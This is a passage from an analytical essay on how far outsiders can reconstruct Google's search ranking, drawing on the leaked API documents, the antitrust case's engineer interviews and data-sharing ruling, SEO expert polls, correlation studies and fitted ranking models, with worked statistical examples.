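Later in the same article, King gave a milder account, in which Google's statements were probably attempts to mislead spammers, and many honest SEOs, rather than intentional lies. This account fits the evidence better. A person can mislead without saying anything false, for example by answering a question about "domain authority" as if it concerned only Moz's product. To show that a representative lied, King would need to know what the representative meant, what Google's systems did at the time, and whether the representative knew it. The documents are evidence only of what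 the systems did, and only for 2024 or shortly before.

Even read narrowly, the denials don't reflect well on Google. Someone who asks how long a new site stays in the sandbox wants to know whether new sites face a delay. "There is no sandbox" gives that person no hint that Google holds back some new sites as spam, if it does. Mueller may not have known about the twiddler, or may have wanted to keep it from spammers. Either way, an outsider should treat a short denial as an answer only to the exact words of the question. King suggested that Google's representatives say they can't talk about such things, which would preserve the company's credibility without leaving outsiders any worse off.

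### Matching guesses to 14,014 attributes

King ended the article by telling SEOs that "we have been right all along". But accidental matches are an even bigger problem here than with the Yandex factors, because the list is seven times as long.

Suppose an SEO has a false belief about Google, and each attribute has a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing to support it by accident. The chance that at least one of the 14,014 attributes does is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^14,014, or about 94%. For the 1,922 factors in the Yandex file, the same calculation gives 32%. The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, and the formula treats the attributes as independent when many are variations on one another. But the calculation gives an idea of how quickly accidental matches become likely as a list grows.

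If a true belief would have a match 97% of the time, someone who gave a belief an even chance of being true should raise that only to about 51% on finding a match, but lower it to about 33% on finding none. With a list this long, a failure to match is more informative than a match.

King did report several failures, but the way an analyst interprets a failure can turn it back into support:

| Topic | What King found | What King made of it |
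|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | No attribute with that name | Google measures long clicks, which amount to the same thing |
| Disavowed links, which site owners ask Google to ignore | No mention | Google may use the requests to train spam filters, as King had long assumed |
| Ideal length of a page title | No attribute that counts a title's characters | Illyes was right that SEOs had made it up |
| Treatment of small sites | A score called smallPersonalSite | Google could use it to promote small sites or to demote them |

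The first interpretation is reasonable, because a long click and a long visit are nearly the same event. The second is weaker, because disavowed links would be absent if King's theory were right, but also if Google stored the requests in another system or ignored them. The title-length case is the clearest failure, and King gave Illyes credit for it.

The smallPersonalSite attribute appeared under a heading suggesting that Google may be hurting small sites on purpose. Google's documentation describes it as a score for "small personal site promotion", which suggests the opposite. King noticed the conflict and wondered why Google wasn't using the score to help small sites. A reader who saw only the attribute's name could have taken it as evidence for either view.

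Analysts also disagreed about whether a match existed. In its guidelines, Google tells human raters to consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which SEOs shorten to E-E-A-T. Fishkin found only one mention of topical expertise, in connection with reviews on Google Maps, and worried that E-E-A-T was "80% propaganda, 20% substance". Gandhi thought the same leak confirmed that these qualities matter. The result depends partly on the search term. A search for "expertise" finds almost nothing useful, but a search for "authoritative" finds an attribute called unauthoritativeScore, which Google describes as one of the page quality signals in Q*.

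Fishkin urged readers not to cite an attribute as proof that Google uses something in ranking. A fair test of SEOs' beliefs would also have to start from claims they published before March 2024, and the testers would have to fix the wording of each claim and what counts as a match before opening the documents. The claims would need to be specific enough to fail, such as "Google holds back every new site for its first few months", because almost any mention of age would match a loose claim like "Google uses the age of a site".

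The people doing the matching should not know which claims SEOs believe, and the list should include some invented ones. Pairs of opposites would be especially useful, such as claims that Google promotes small sites and that it demotes them. If invented claims found matches nearly as often as real ones, the matches would mean little.

The three disputes are closer to a fair test than most of the matches. Google denied the claims before 2024, so people must have made them before the leak. But King chose denials that an attribute seemed to contradict, and did not count those that the documents didn't contradict.

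A fair test would also have to report every claim that had no match in the leaked documentation. Such a claim would count as undecided rather than contradicted, because Google could store the data somewhere else. If analysts leave these claims out, SEOs' record will look better the more wrong guesses they make, because each guess is another chance of an accidental match.

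## What the Google antitrust case disclosed

Google's leaked documents contain thousands of names but no formulas, and some of the missing explanation came out in court. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In the dispute over remedies that followed, the government wanted Google to share data with rivals, and Google objected that rivals could use the data to copy its ranking. Both sides therefore had to take a position on how much of a ranking system an outsider can reconstruct, and from what data.

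The fullest accounts of the ranking are the notes of two calls in early 2025, one with Pandu Nayak and one with Hyung-Jin Kim. The Justice Department has published them with many passages blacked out. The engineers were talking to Google's lawyers, some consultants and James Allan, a computer scientist who later testified for the company. They weren't under oath, and nobody from the government was there to question them. They had little reason to mislead their own side's expert about how the signals work, but Google's interest in winning the case gave them a reason to slant what they said about how easily a rival could copy the signals.

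### Curves and thresholds

Kim said that engineers make almost every Google signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which rely on language models. In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint of a signal's S-shaped curve. Even when engineers fit the curve by regression, they can plot, inspect and adjust the result.

Google works this way so that its engineers know what to fix when something breaks. Kim thought this gave the company an advantage over Microsoft, whose machine-learning systems were, in Kim's view, more complex and harder to repair. Nayak gave the example of the query "did the Holocaust occur", for which Google had reportedly put a Holocaust denier's page at the top of the results. Engineers changed the ranking so that reliable pages come first. They had to be careful, because a variety of results is useful for a query like "Michael Jordan"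 but harmful for this one.

Hand-made signals should encourage SEOs a little, because each one has a definite curve to discover, unlike a factor in Yandex's MatrixNet. Nayak also said that Google designs its signals to affect ranking monotonically, so a higher value always pushes a page in the same direction.

But the direction is of little use without the threshold. Suppose that a signal measures the share of visitors who stay on a page for more than a minute, and that Google converts this share, x, into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − m))), where m is the midpoint of the curve. The signal and the numbers are invented. A site owner improves a page and raises the share from 35% to 45%:

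| Midpoint of the curve | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 70% | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The same work has about 80 times the effect in the first case. An SEO who found the signal's name in the leak, and even guessed the shape of the curve, still couldn't tell whether the work was worth doing. Kim said this curve-fitting happens at every level of signals and gave five examples, but the public version of the notes redacts all five.

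### Topicality, quality and popularity

Kim sorted the ingredients of the final score into three broad groups: topicality, Navboost and quality.

Topicality, or T*, is Google's measure of how well a page fits a query. It combines at least three signals, which Google calls ABC:

- Anchors are links from other pages to this one.
- Body is the words on the page itself.
- Clicks measure how long users have stayed on the page before going back to the results.

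Kim described the core of topicality as standard, "old style" information retrieval. Engineers changed it constantly until about 2020 and have changed it less since. A careful SEO's finding about topicality therefore had a better chance of lasting in 2022 than in 2015, when it might have been out of date within a year.

Quality, or Q*, depends much less on the query. Kim described it as largely static and based mostly on the site, so Google can work out most of it before anyone searches. But if a query calls for narrow technical information, Google may prefer a more technical site to a good general one. Together with the leaked description of siteAuthority as "applied in Qstar", Kim's account is strong evidence that Google rates sites in a way that carries over from one query to the next.

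Kim called Q* "incredibly important" but gave no weight for it in the public notes. The evidence about what goes into it is also weaker than it looks. The court wrote that quality measures come largely from sources other than user data. To support the claim that most of the signal comes from the page itself, it quoted a question that the government's side asked Allan and treated that question as close to a concession. This is a weak basis for concluding anything about weights, including that PageRank is only a small part of quality.

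Popularity is another of Google's top-level signals, and it bears on the dispute over Chrome that the leaked attribute chromeInTotal couldn't settle. Kim mentioned a popularity signal that "uses Chrome data". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that this evidence and a second exhibit suggest popularity is based on visits that Chrome records and on the number of links to a page. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, called popularity and quality "fundamental ranking signals".

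The claim that Google uses Chrome visits as an input to ranking counts as confirmed, at least for 2025, but their weight in ranking is still unsettled. The court was cautious because no witness had testified about the visits.

A component whose name is also blacked out combines the signals into a single score, which sets the order of the ordinary results. Nayak's notes, also published by the Justice Department, omit the weights inside each top-level signal and the rule for combining those signals. The formula SEOs have wanted for twenty years is therefore still secret, although its outline is now fairly clear.

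### Where learned models limit the picture

RankEmbed, which Nayak called one of Google's primary signals trained with language models, turns the query and each page into lists of numbers. It scores a page by multiplying each number in the query's list by the matching number in the page's list and adding up the results. If the query becomes (0.6, 0.8), a page with the list (0.5, 0.7) scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86, and a page with the list (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.62. Comparing these lists lets RankEmbed match a page about myocardial infarction to a search for heart attacks, even if the page never contains the words "heart attack". RankEmbed has no threshold to find, and real lists are much longer, with individual numbers that usually have no meaning a person could name.

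DeepRank is built on the language model BERT. Nayak said Google found it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and that using both together gave better results than before. According to Kim, a system called eDeepRank is meant to do this to make DeepRank more transparent, though Kim didn't know the details. If Google has to build a separate system to understand its own model, an SEO working from a list of search results is unlikely to find a readable rule in it.

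Kim's "almost every signal" also describes only how many signals are hand-made, and a few learned signals could matter more than dozens of hand-made ones. RankBrain, for instance, works only near the top of the results, where most of the commercial competition is. Kim's account is least complete for that part of the ranking, which is where an SEO works when trying to move a page from eighth place to third.

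The evidence about RankEmbed is not entirely consistent. Nayak said on the January call that it can perform poorly on rare queries, but testified at the 2023 trial that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, had particularly helped with them. Both statements could be true, because a model might improve the results for rare queries as one signal among many and still do badly if it ranked pages alone.

FastSearch, a Google technology that quickly finds web pages for AI products, is the closest thing to a test of that possibility. It relies mainly on RankEmbed, and the AI products use the pages to ground their answers in current information. The court found its results less reliable than those of ordinary Google Search. FastSearch also sacrifices quality for speed in other ways, so the difference can't all be attributed to its reliance on RankEmbed, but it suggests that one learned model, even one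 trained by Google, accounts for only part of the quality of Google's search results.

Nayak added that Google was rethinking search from the ground up and giving language models a larger role. If that work succeeds, Kim's curves may soon describe less and less of the system.

### What reconstruction would take, according to insiders

Kim said that the leaked documents list some ranking components but not their specific curves and thresholds. According to the Justice Department's notes, Kim thought an outsider couldn't work out the ranking from the documents, but probably could from the data. This data is Google's record of what people searched for, which pages they saw and what they clicked.

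With that record, Kim thought, a competitor could easily work out the broad groups that make up the final score. It could also learn which sites Google treats as authoritative and copy Tangram, the system that decides when to show features such as maps and information panels alongside the ordinary links. Kim gave the example of the box that offers help to people who search about suicide. Google put a great deal of work into the curves and thresholds that decide when it appears. A rival with the logs could avoid that work by looking at which searches had triggered the box.

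Kim's claim about Q* is plausible because averaging a site's positions over many queries can help isolate a fixed quality score. Suppose each position depends on that score plus many influences that vary from query to query. If those influences are independent, averaging over 100 queries cuts the error to a tenth, and averaging over 10,000 cuts it to a hundredth. Topicality is harder to recover this way because it changes with every query.

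A tool vendor could try the same thing with ordinary results pages. But popularity is also largely fixed for a given site, so the average would measure the site's overall standing rather than Q* alone. Fitting a curve also requires seeing both its input and its output. SEOs can read the words on a page and count many of its links, so they have a chance of fitting curves for A and B. They can't see the clicks on other people's pages, so they have no comparable way to plot C or Navboost.

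Nayak went further and claimed that a competitor could do without the signals by using distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce an existing system's outputs. He pointed to RankEmbed, which Google had trained on a sample from one month of searches. The court's opinion says RankEmbed was trained on 70 days of logs, perhaps referring to a different version, and that with a hundredth of the data it gave better results than earlier ranking models.

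Both halves of Kim's statement helped Google. If the leak had already revealed the curves, Google would have had little left to protect, and if the click data revealed nothing, sharing it would do little harm. The first half is easy to check, because the leaked documents contain no scoring functions. The second is a prediction by someone who knew the system very well but had never had to work it out from the outside.

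The government had the opposite interest. A heading in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) states that a language model "cannot be used to replicate" Google's search engine. In the department's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), the government argued that Google could share index and user data without undue risk of reverse engineering.

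### What Google must share and what stays secret

Judge Amit Mehta ruled on these arguments on September 2, 2025. Mehta reasoned that Google's illegal contracts had brought it far more searches than its rivals received, and that rivals should therefore get some of the data those searches produced. Google could keep what its engineers had made from the data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia divided the material as follows:

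| Data | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Page identifiers, addresses and a note of duplicates | Share once | Helps rivals find pages worth crawling |
| Dates when Google first saw and last crawled a page | Share once | Helps rivals keep their indexes fresh |
| Spam score | Share once | Helps rivals avoid worthless pages |
| Flag for type of device | Share once | Helps rivals find pages suited to phones |
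| Records of searches and clicks behind Glue and RankEmbed | Share at least twice, up to a limit | Comes directly from Google's larger number of users |
| Quality score | Keep secret | Comes mostly from sources other than users |
| Popularity score | Keep secret | The government didn't show how far it depends on user data |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | Keep secret | Comes from data feeds and engineering |

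Glue is a log of searches that includes the Navboost data. It records each query's wording, the user's location and type of device, everything on the results page, and what the user clicked or hovered over. Google uses 13 months of this data, an amount that would take Bing more than 17 years to collect.

The government had asked for much more, including every signal derived "in any part" from user data. Mehta compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid. Under the government's request, if the base included a single count of clicks, Google would have had to hand over every layer above it, however much engineering had gone into them.

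The line between raw data and engineering is less clear than the table suggests. Mehta refused to order disclosure of the popularity score partly because of gaps in the evidence about its use of user data. But he required Google to share the spam score, even though he concedes in a footnote that the evidence doesn't establish how far that score uses such data either.

Google argued that rivals could reverse engineer the quality and popularity scores. Mehta kept the scores secret but said he didn't need to consider that argument, so the ruling doesn't support Kim's view of Q*.

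Mehta also rejected a proposal that would have given rivals a better way to experiment. Google must sell its search results to qualifying competitors for five years, and in the first year they may use them for up to 40% of their queries. The government also wanted to let these competitors send synthetic queries, which are made-up searches sent only to see what Google returns. SEOs do roughly this by hand, but the competitors could have done it on a much larger scale and with Google's cooperation. Mehta found no industry testimony that such queries improve search quality, and said the purchased results were meant to support competitors while they built their own systems.

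Ordinary contracts for search results also restrict how customers use the results. Google forbids its customers to scrape them, and a Yahoo witness testified that Microsoft limits the use of its results for "algorithmic training or reverse engineering". These restrictions show that both companies want to prevent copying, but not that copying would succeed.

### Could a rival train a model to mimic Google?

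Google's main technical objection to sharing the search and click records came from Allan, who testified that a competitor could use them to fine-tune a language model to mimic Google's ranking. Mehta called the concern "overstated" and gave several reasons.

Allan had conceded under questioning that the goal was to see whether rivals could improve their systems, "not whether they could be as good as Google". The order was meant to help them improve. Allan also accepted that a rival would still need its own technology and infrastructure, and that copying Google's many components would be "a long slog". Parts of Allan's opinion assumed that rivals would receive information the government had since dropped from its request, such as the terms Google identifies as most important in a query or page. Other parts assumed they would have the quality and popularity scores, which Google will keep.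 Because disclosures are limited in number, a rival's data will usually be older than Google's.

Privacy protection will weaken the data further. One method, k-anonymity, releases a record only if at least k people share it, so that nobody can trace an unusual search about a rare disease to one person in a small town. In one example from the trial, Google's privacy filters had removed 99% of queries from data it released under a European law. Such filters remove rare queries first, and smaller search engines need the most help with those queries. The court cites a study by Allcott and colleagues in which more than 38.7% of Bing's desktop searches over a year were for queries made fewer than 100 times. Setting k at 100 would remove at least that share of searches from such a dataset.

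These are good reasons to doubt that a rival could clone Google from the shared records, but they are weaker against Kim's narrower claim. A company might recover the threshold for showing the suicide box, or a rough ranking of sites by authority, and still be far from matching Google's results. Mehta was also deciding whether Google had proved enough harm to block the order, and he admitted he had no expertise in how engineers build generative AI.

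### The judgment and the appeals

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its final judgment, which lasts six years, in December 2025. To receive data, a competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. It must qualify again every year, a requirement that Google wanted and the government called red tape. SEOs will therefore not get the records that Kim considered revealing unless they work for a company that qualifies and are allowed to use them.

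Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and asked the court to suspend the ruling in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In the request, quoted in PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*, the company argued that sharing vast amounts of proprietary information with competitors would "irreparably harm Google."

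Mehta refused a partial stay in May. The data sharing was still months away, and neither side had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" it might cause, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). So nobody had yet tested Kim's prediction. Google may ask again once a competitor is lined up to receive the data, according to Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026).

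Two weeks later Google asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to overturn the finding that it had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). If Google wins on that point, the order to share data will lose its legal basis.

The government has appealed too. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, defends the data sharing and argues that Mehta was wrong to let Google keep paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The two sides jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the case, hoping for argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still disputing in the lower court what the order requires. Google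 told Mehta that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond anything the court had imagined, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

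## Correlation studies and models fitted to search results

SEOs cannot access Google's search and click records, but anyone can collect thousands of results pages and compare high-ranking pages with lower-ranking ones. Tool vendors and academics have done this since at least 2005. Before large datasets were common, SEOs relied mostly on one another's opinions.

### Polling the experts

In October 2005 Rand Fishkin, whose company SEOmoz later became Moz, scored a list of ranking factors out of five. The page's title scored highest, at 4.57. Fishkin based the scores on his "personal opinions", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *The Search Engine Ranking Factors by SEOmoz* (2005).

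Fishkin and Pollard (2007) then polled 37 specialists, who scored more than 50 factors from 1 (no influence) to 5 (strongly weighted). Fishkin thought the results held 90–95% of the knowledge anyone needed about Google's algorithm. A selection:

| Factor | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Search term in the page's title | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Anchor text (the clickable words) of links to the page | 4.4 | 0.8 |
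| Links to the whole site | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Age of the site | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Clicks, time on page and direct visits | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Search term in the meta description | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Valid HTML code | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In 2025, Hyung-Jin Kim named anchors and clicks among the three fundamental signals of topicality. The panel had rightly included anchors, but it gave user behavior a middling score, with wide disagreement among its members, and Fishkin and Pollard described Google's use of such data as "purely speculation". Kim's account doesn't show how much clicks counted in 2007. Still, the 90–95% figure was bold, given that the list left open whether Google used clicks at all.

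A low standard deviation means that the experts agreed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because SEOs read the same blogs and go to the same conferences. The poll also gave answers based on careful tests the same weight as answers based on hunches. One panelist, Jill Whalen, reported tests in which marking a headline as a heading made no difference to rankings, but the panel still gave search terms in the main heading an average score of 3.3.

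Moz was still running such polls in 2015, when it asked 150 marketers about more than 90 factors (Schwartz, 2015, *Moz Releases 2015 Search Engine Ranking Factors Study*). The share of the algorithm that experts attributed to links to the individual page had fallen from 43% in 2009 to about 15%. Yet Fishkin (2015), in *Search Ranking Factors in 2015*, noted that the measured correlations between links and rankings had stayed much the same. Either the experts had lowered their estimates when the weight of these links hadn't changed, or the weight had changed and the correlations didn't reflect it.

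### Spearman's coefficient on five pages

A correlation study compares page features with ranking positions across many searches, without changing anything. Most of the studies that SEOs cite use Spearman's coefficient, which measures how closely two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of pages, and d is the difference between a page's rank on the feature and its position in the results. Suppose a search returns five pages, and an SEO counts the sites that link to each one:

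| Position | Linking sites | Rank by linking sites | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A coefficient of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The coefficient depends only on order. If the first page had 120,000 linking sites instead of 120, ρ would still be 0.8. This is convenient because link counts vary enormously, but a site owner can't use ρ to estimate how much another link would help.

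Five pages are also very little evidence. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 8 give a coefficient of at least 0.8, so a feature with no connection to ranking would reach that level in about one search in 15. Vendors therefore average the coefficient over many searches. Moz's *Search Engine Ranking Factors 2015* (2015) used 17,600 searches. Smart Insights' *Update to Moz SEO Ranking Factors recommendations* gives the number as 16,521 and adds that Moz took the top 50 results for each.

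With that much data, chance has little effect on the average coefficients. On a list of 50 results, an irrelevant feature typically gets a coefficient within about 0.14 of zero. Averaging over 17,600 searches would reduce that margin to about 0.001 if the searches were independent. They aren't quite, because the same big sites appear in many of them, but even the coefficient of 0.04 that Moz found for HTTPS (encrypted web connections) is unlikely to be due to chance.

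Small studies are far less reliable. *Important Factors for Improving Google Search Rank* (Ziakis, Vlachopoulou and colleagues, 2019) measured 21 features on three searches. Loading time had a coefficient of −0.64 for "hotel athens" and 0.44 for "email marketing". The average over the three searches was 0.02, which is not close to the coefficient for any of them.

Averaging the data first can also inflate a correlation. Semrush's *Ranking Factors Study 2024* (2024) covers the top 20 results for 16,298 searches. Semrush says it correlated each position with the average value of a factor at that position, which would remove most of the noise and make weak trends look strong. Its authority score for whole domains averaged 67 in the top ten and 57 in the next ten. If the average at every position in the top ten was higher than at every position in the next ten, ρ would have to be at least 0.5.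 Semrush reported 0.21, so it probably correlated individual pages instead, which would avoid this inflation.

### Social shares and traffic

A feature can correlate with ranking even if the search engine gives it no weight. Suppose an engine ranks five pages purely by quality. People also share good pages more often, so each page gets ten shares for every point of quality, plus or minus some luck:

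| Position | Quality | Luck | Shares | Rank by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −10 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | +15 | 95 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | −20 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | +15 | 55 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The coefficient for shares is 0.8, the same as for links in the earlier example, though this engine does not use shares to rank pages. If the owner of the fifth page bought a thousand shares, the page would stay fifth. Statisticians call this confounding, and quality is the confounder.

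In the simple case where quality is the only thing that shares and ranking have in common, the ordinary correlation between them is the product of their correlations with quality. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with quality would give a correlation of 0.3 between shares and ranking.

Searchmetrics, another tool vendor, found similar correlations for social media, with 0.33 for Facebook comments, 0.31 for Facebook likes and 0.28 for tweets, according to MarketingCharts. It cautioned that none of its correlations were causal. Moz also found a positive correlation, but said there was strong reason to believe that Google didn't use share counts directly. Cyrus Shepard of Moz pointed out that widely shared pages also get more visibility and links, according to aimClear's *2015 SEO Ranking Factors*.

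In a November 2018 post on Moz's blog, Russ Jones used timing to try to separate causes from mere correlates. A cause comes before its effect, so a real ranking factor should predict later changes in position. Jones collected 10,000 results pages and looked for neighboring results in the "wrong" order, such as a third-place page with more links than the second-place page. Two weeks later, Jones checked whether Google had swapped them.

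| Feature on which the lower page was ahead | Pairs that had swapped |
|---|---|
| None (random pairs) | 18.93% |
| Facebook shares | 18.31% |
| Number of linking sites | 20.58% |

Links predicted ranking changes slightly better than chance, and shares slightly worse than chance. This fits the view that high rankings lead to shares rather than the reverse. But Jones went too far in saying that the method can automatically rule out a lagging feature as a cause. As he acknowledged, it detects a cause only if Moz notices a change before Google does. If Google read share counts every minute, it would already have adjusted the ranking by the time Moz collected the page, and shares wouldn't predict any later change. A feature that changes before the ranking isn't necessarily a cause either, because a news story might bring a site links one week and improve its ranking the next for a reason other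 than the links.

The history of traffic data makes correlations harder to dismiss. Fishkin's 2015 slides described traffic as strongly correlated with rankings. Semrush later measured direct traffic, which is visits from people who go straight to a site instead of following a link. It made up 31% of visits to the domains of top-ten pages and 29% for the next ten, and the correlation coefficient was only 0.09. Semrush warned against inferring a clear connection between direct traffic and rankings. It also described a general "chicken or the egg" problem, in which a high ranking itself brings a page traffic and links.

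Those are good reasons for doubt, and they apply to shares and traffic alike. Yet Kim's notes mention a popularity signal that uses Chrome data, and the court thought the signal was probably based partly on visits. An SEO who concluded from the usual warning that visits had no influence on ranking would have been wrong, at least by 2025. Semrush's figure doesn't show that visits affect ranking either, because it measures the share of visits that are direct, not the number of visits. A village bakery with nine direct visitors out of ten has a direct share of 90%, while a national newspaper might have 30% and millions more visits.

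In a correlation study, a feature that Google ignores can look the same as one that it uses. Fishkin later accepted part of the blame for the confusion and wrote on SparkToro's site that Moz had "mistakenly called it 'ranking factors.'" Semrush still used that name in 2024 and declared text relevance the top factor. It measured relevance by comparing each page with the content of the results for the same search. Pages that already ranked well therefore helped set the standard, which may account for some of the correlation.

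### Low correlations can mislead too

Fishkin argued that correlation data is useful for debunking. One of the slides addresses the complaint that Google ranks sites higher if they buy more ads. It presents a correlation of −0.03 as disproof that more ad slots lead to higher rankings. This doesn't answer the complaint, because an ad slot is a space where a page displays ads, and the page's owner may never have bought an ad.

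Even with the right measurement, a low correlation would be weak evidence against an effect, because correlation studies look only at pages that already rank well. Suppose Google adds a score for links to a score for text, with equal weight, and three pages make it to the top:

| Position | Links | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The coefficient for links is −1, so an analyst might conclude that links hurt rankings, even though they make up half of the formula. A page with few links and poor text would have scored too low to appear. Among the pages that do appear, those with weaker text tend to have more links, which hides the benefit of links. The numbers in this example are extreme, but the same selection affects any study of the top 20 or 50 results.

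Sometimes the top results hardly differ on a feature. In Semrush's data, 98% of the top ten pages used HTTPS, and so did 98% of the next ten, so comparing the two groups can't reveal much about how much weight Google gives HTTPS. Moz found a low correlation for HTTPS and thought it might fit Google's claim that HTTPS is a tie-breaker. But Fishkin noted that many features Google says have no effect had higher correlations. If Google's account is right, ranking features by correlation would put those unused features above HTTPS, which Google does use.

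A curved relationship can also produce a coefficient near zero. Search Engine Land's *How to boost SEO decision-making with correlation analysis* gives the example of keyword density, the proportion of a page's words that match the query. Too few matches may make the page seem irrelevant, and too many may make it look like spam. These effects would mostly cancel out in Spearman's coefficient, leaving it close to zero. Jones listed keyword density among the factors that correlation studies had ruled out, but one would expect a low coefficient if Google penalized both extremes.

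### A model that predicted Google's top ten

A better method is to consider many features at once and fit the weights that best reproduce the ranking. Bifet, Castillo and colleagues tried this early, in *An Analysis of Factors Used in Search Engine Ranking* (2005). They treated estimating the hidden scores as a classification problem, fitted linear and non-linear models to Google's results, and tested the models on held-out data. They concluded that the features they could observe were not enough to approximate Google's scoring function well.

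Su, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *How to Improve Your Google Ranking*, had more success. They turned to fitted models after failing to get enough data from their own test sites. In May 2009 they collected Google's top 100 pages for each of 60 one-word queries, such as "potassium", "crescendo", "supernova" and "traceroute". They chose single technical words to avoid complications such as plurals.

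For each page they recorded 17 features, including the PageRank score that Google then displayed in its browser toolbar, the ages of the page and the site, and how often the query appeared in places such as the title, headings and web address. They fitted the model to 15 randomly chosen queries and tested it on the other 45.

The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. To choose the weights, Su and colleagues used linear programming, a method for minimizing a total subject to constraints. The total here is a penalty for disagreeing with Google:

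Penalty = Σ cᵢ × |i − j| × D(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of pages in which Google put page i above page j. D is 1 if the model reverses their order and 0 if it doesn't. The distance between their positions is |i − j|, and cᵢ gives more weight to mistakes near the top. Reversing Google's 2nd and 40th pages therefore adds 38 times as much to the sum as reversing its 2nd and 3rd.

A single set of weights did poorly, so Su and colleagues added a procedure they called recursive partitioning. The model scores all 100 pages and keeps the best 50. It then rescores those with a new set of weights and keeps 25, and a third set picks the final ten. Su, Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise on Bing in *How to Improve Your Search Engine Ranking* (2014).

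| Model and data | Pages of the top ten predicted | Share of test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google, linear model without partitioning | At least 8 | 18% |
| Google, non-linear model without partitioning | At least 8 | 32% |
| Google, linear model with partitioning | At least 8 | 54% |
| Google, linear model with partitioning | At least 7 | 78% |
| Google, pages less than a day old | At least 9 | 77% |
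| Bing, linear model with partitioning | More than 5 | 44% |

Picking ten of the 100 pages at random would get one right on average, so the Google results are impressive. They also come from queries that weren't used to fit the model. The task was easier than ranking the web, though, because Google had already chosen the 100 candidates. A prediction also counts as correct if the page is anywhere in the top ten, so the model could get a perfect score without identifying which page comes first. Bifet and colleagues had the stricter aim of approximating the scores, which may be one reason they were so much more pessimistic.

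Su and colleagues correctly inferred that Google's ranking was not a simple weighted sum of their features, since both the non-linear model and the partitioning improved the predictions. They also suspected that Google ranked in layers. The antitrust case later revealed that Google's ranking used S-shaped curves and several scoring stages, although the stages differ from theirs and the evidence is from a later period.

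In Su and colleagues' linear model, PageRank had the largest weight, followed by the query's appearance in the hostname, the title, the meta description and the rest of the URL. A second linear method ranked the same five features in the same order. Only one of three popular lists of top factors named PageRank, so Su and colleagues concluded that SEOs had overlooked it.

That was a little unfair to SEOs. Seven of the top ten factors in the 2007 poll concerned links, and Su and colleagues admit in a footnote to their 2010 paper that people may have taken PageRank for granted. The panelists did give a low score, 2.4, to toolbar PageRank, the factor Su and colleagues weighted most heavily, but one panelist complained that the toolbar number was months old and another that it was always out of date.

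Luh, Yang and Huang (2016), in *Estimating Google's search engine ranking function from a search engine optimization perspective*, also fitted a weighted sum to Google's results. They too found that PageRank dominated, but they ranked the title second, followed by the address and the snippet (the text Google displays under a result), which were about equal. Su and colleagues had ranked the query's appearance in the hostname above the title. An SEO deciding whether to buy a new domain name or rewrite some titles would therefore choose differently depending on which model they used.

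### Why good predictions didn't reveal the weights

Many sets of weights can produce the same order. Suppose an outsider sees four pages in the order A, B, C, D, and scores each page's links and title out of ten. Two formulas fit:

| Page | Links | Title | 0.8 × links + 0.2 × title | 0.2 × links + 0.8 × title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
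| D | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Links count four times as much as titles in the first formula and a quarter as much in the second, yet both reproduce the order perfectly. A new page with a links score of 1 and a title score of 10 gets 2.8 from the first formula, which ranks it fourth of the five, and 8.2 from the second, which ranks it first.

The two formulas agree on the original pages because the pages with better titles also have more links. This is common on the real web, where someone who works hard on a page's title often works hard on getting links too. More data helps distinguish the formulas only if it includes pages that break this pattern, like the new one in the example.

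Miklosik, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for constructing optimisation models*, ran into this with a real search, "How to do a cost benefit analysis". They tried different weightings of page features and measured how well each one reproduced Google's first page in June 2017:

| Feature | First weighting | Second weighting | Third weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of the page | 39% | 50% | 50% |
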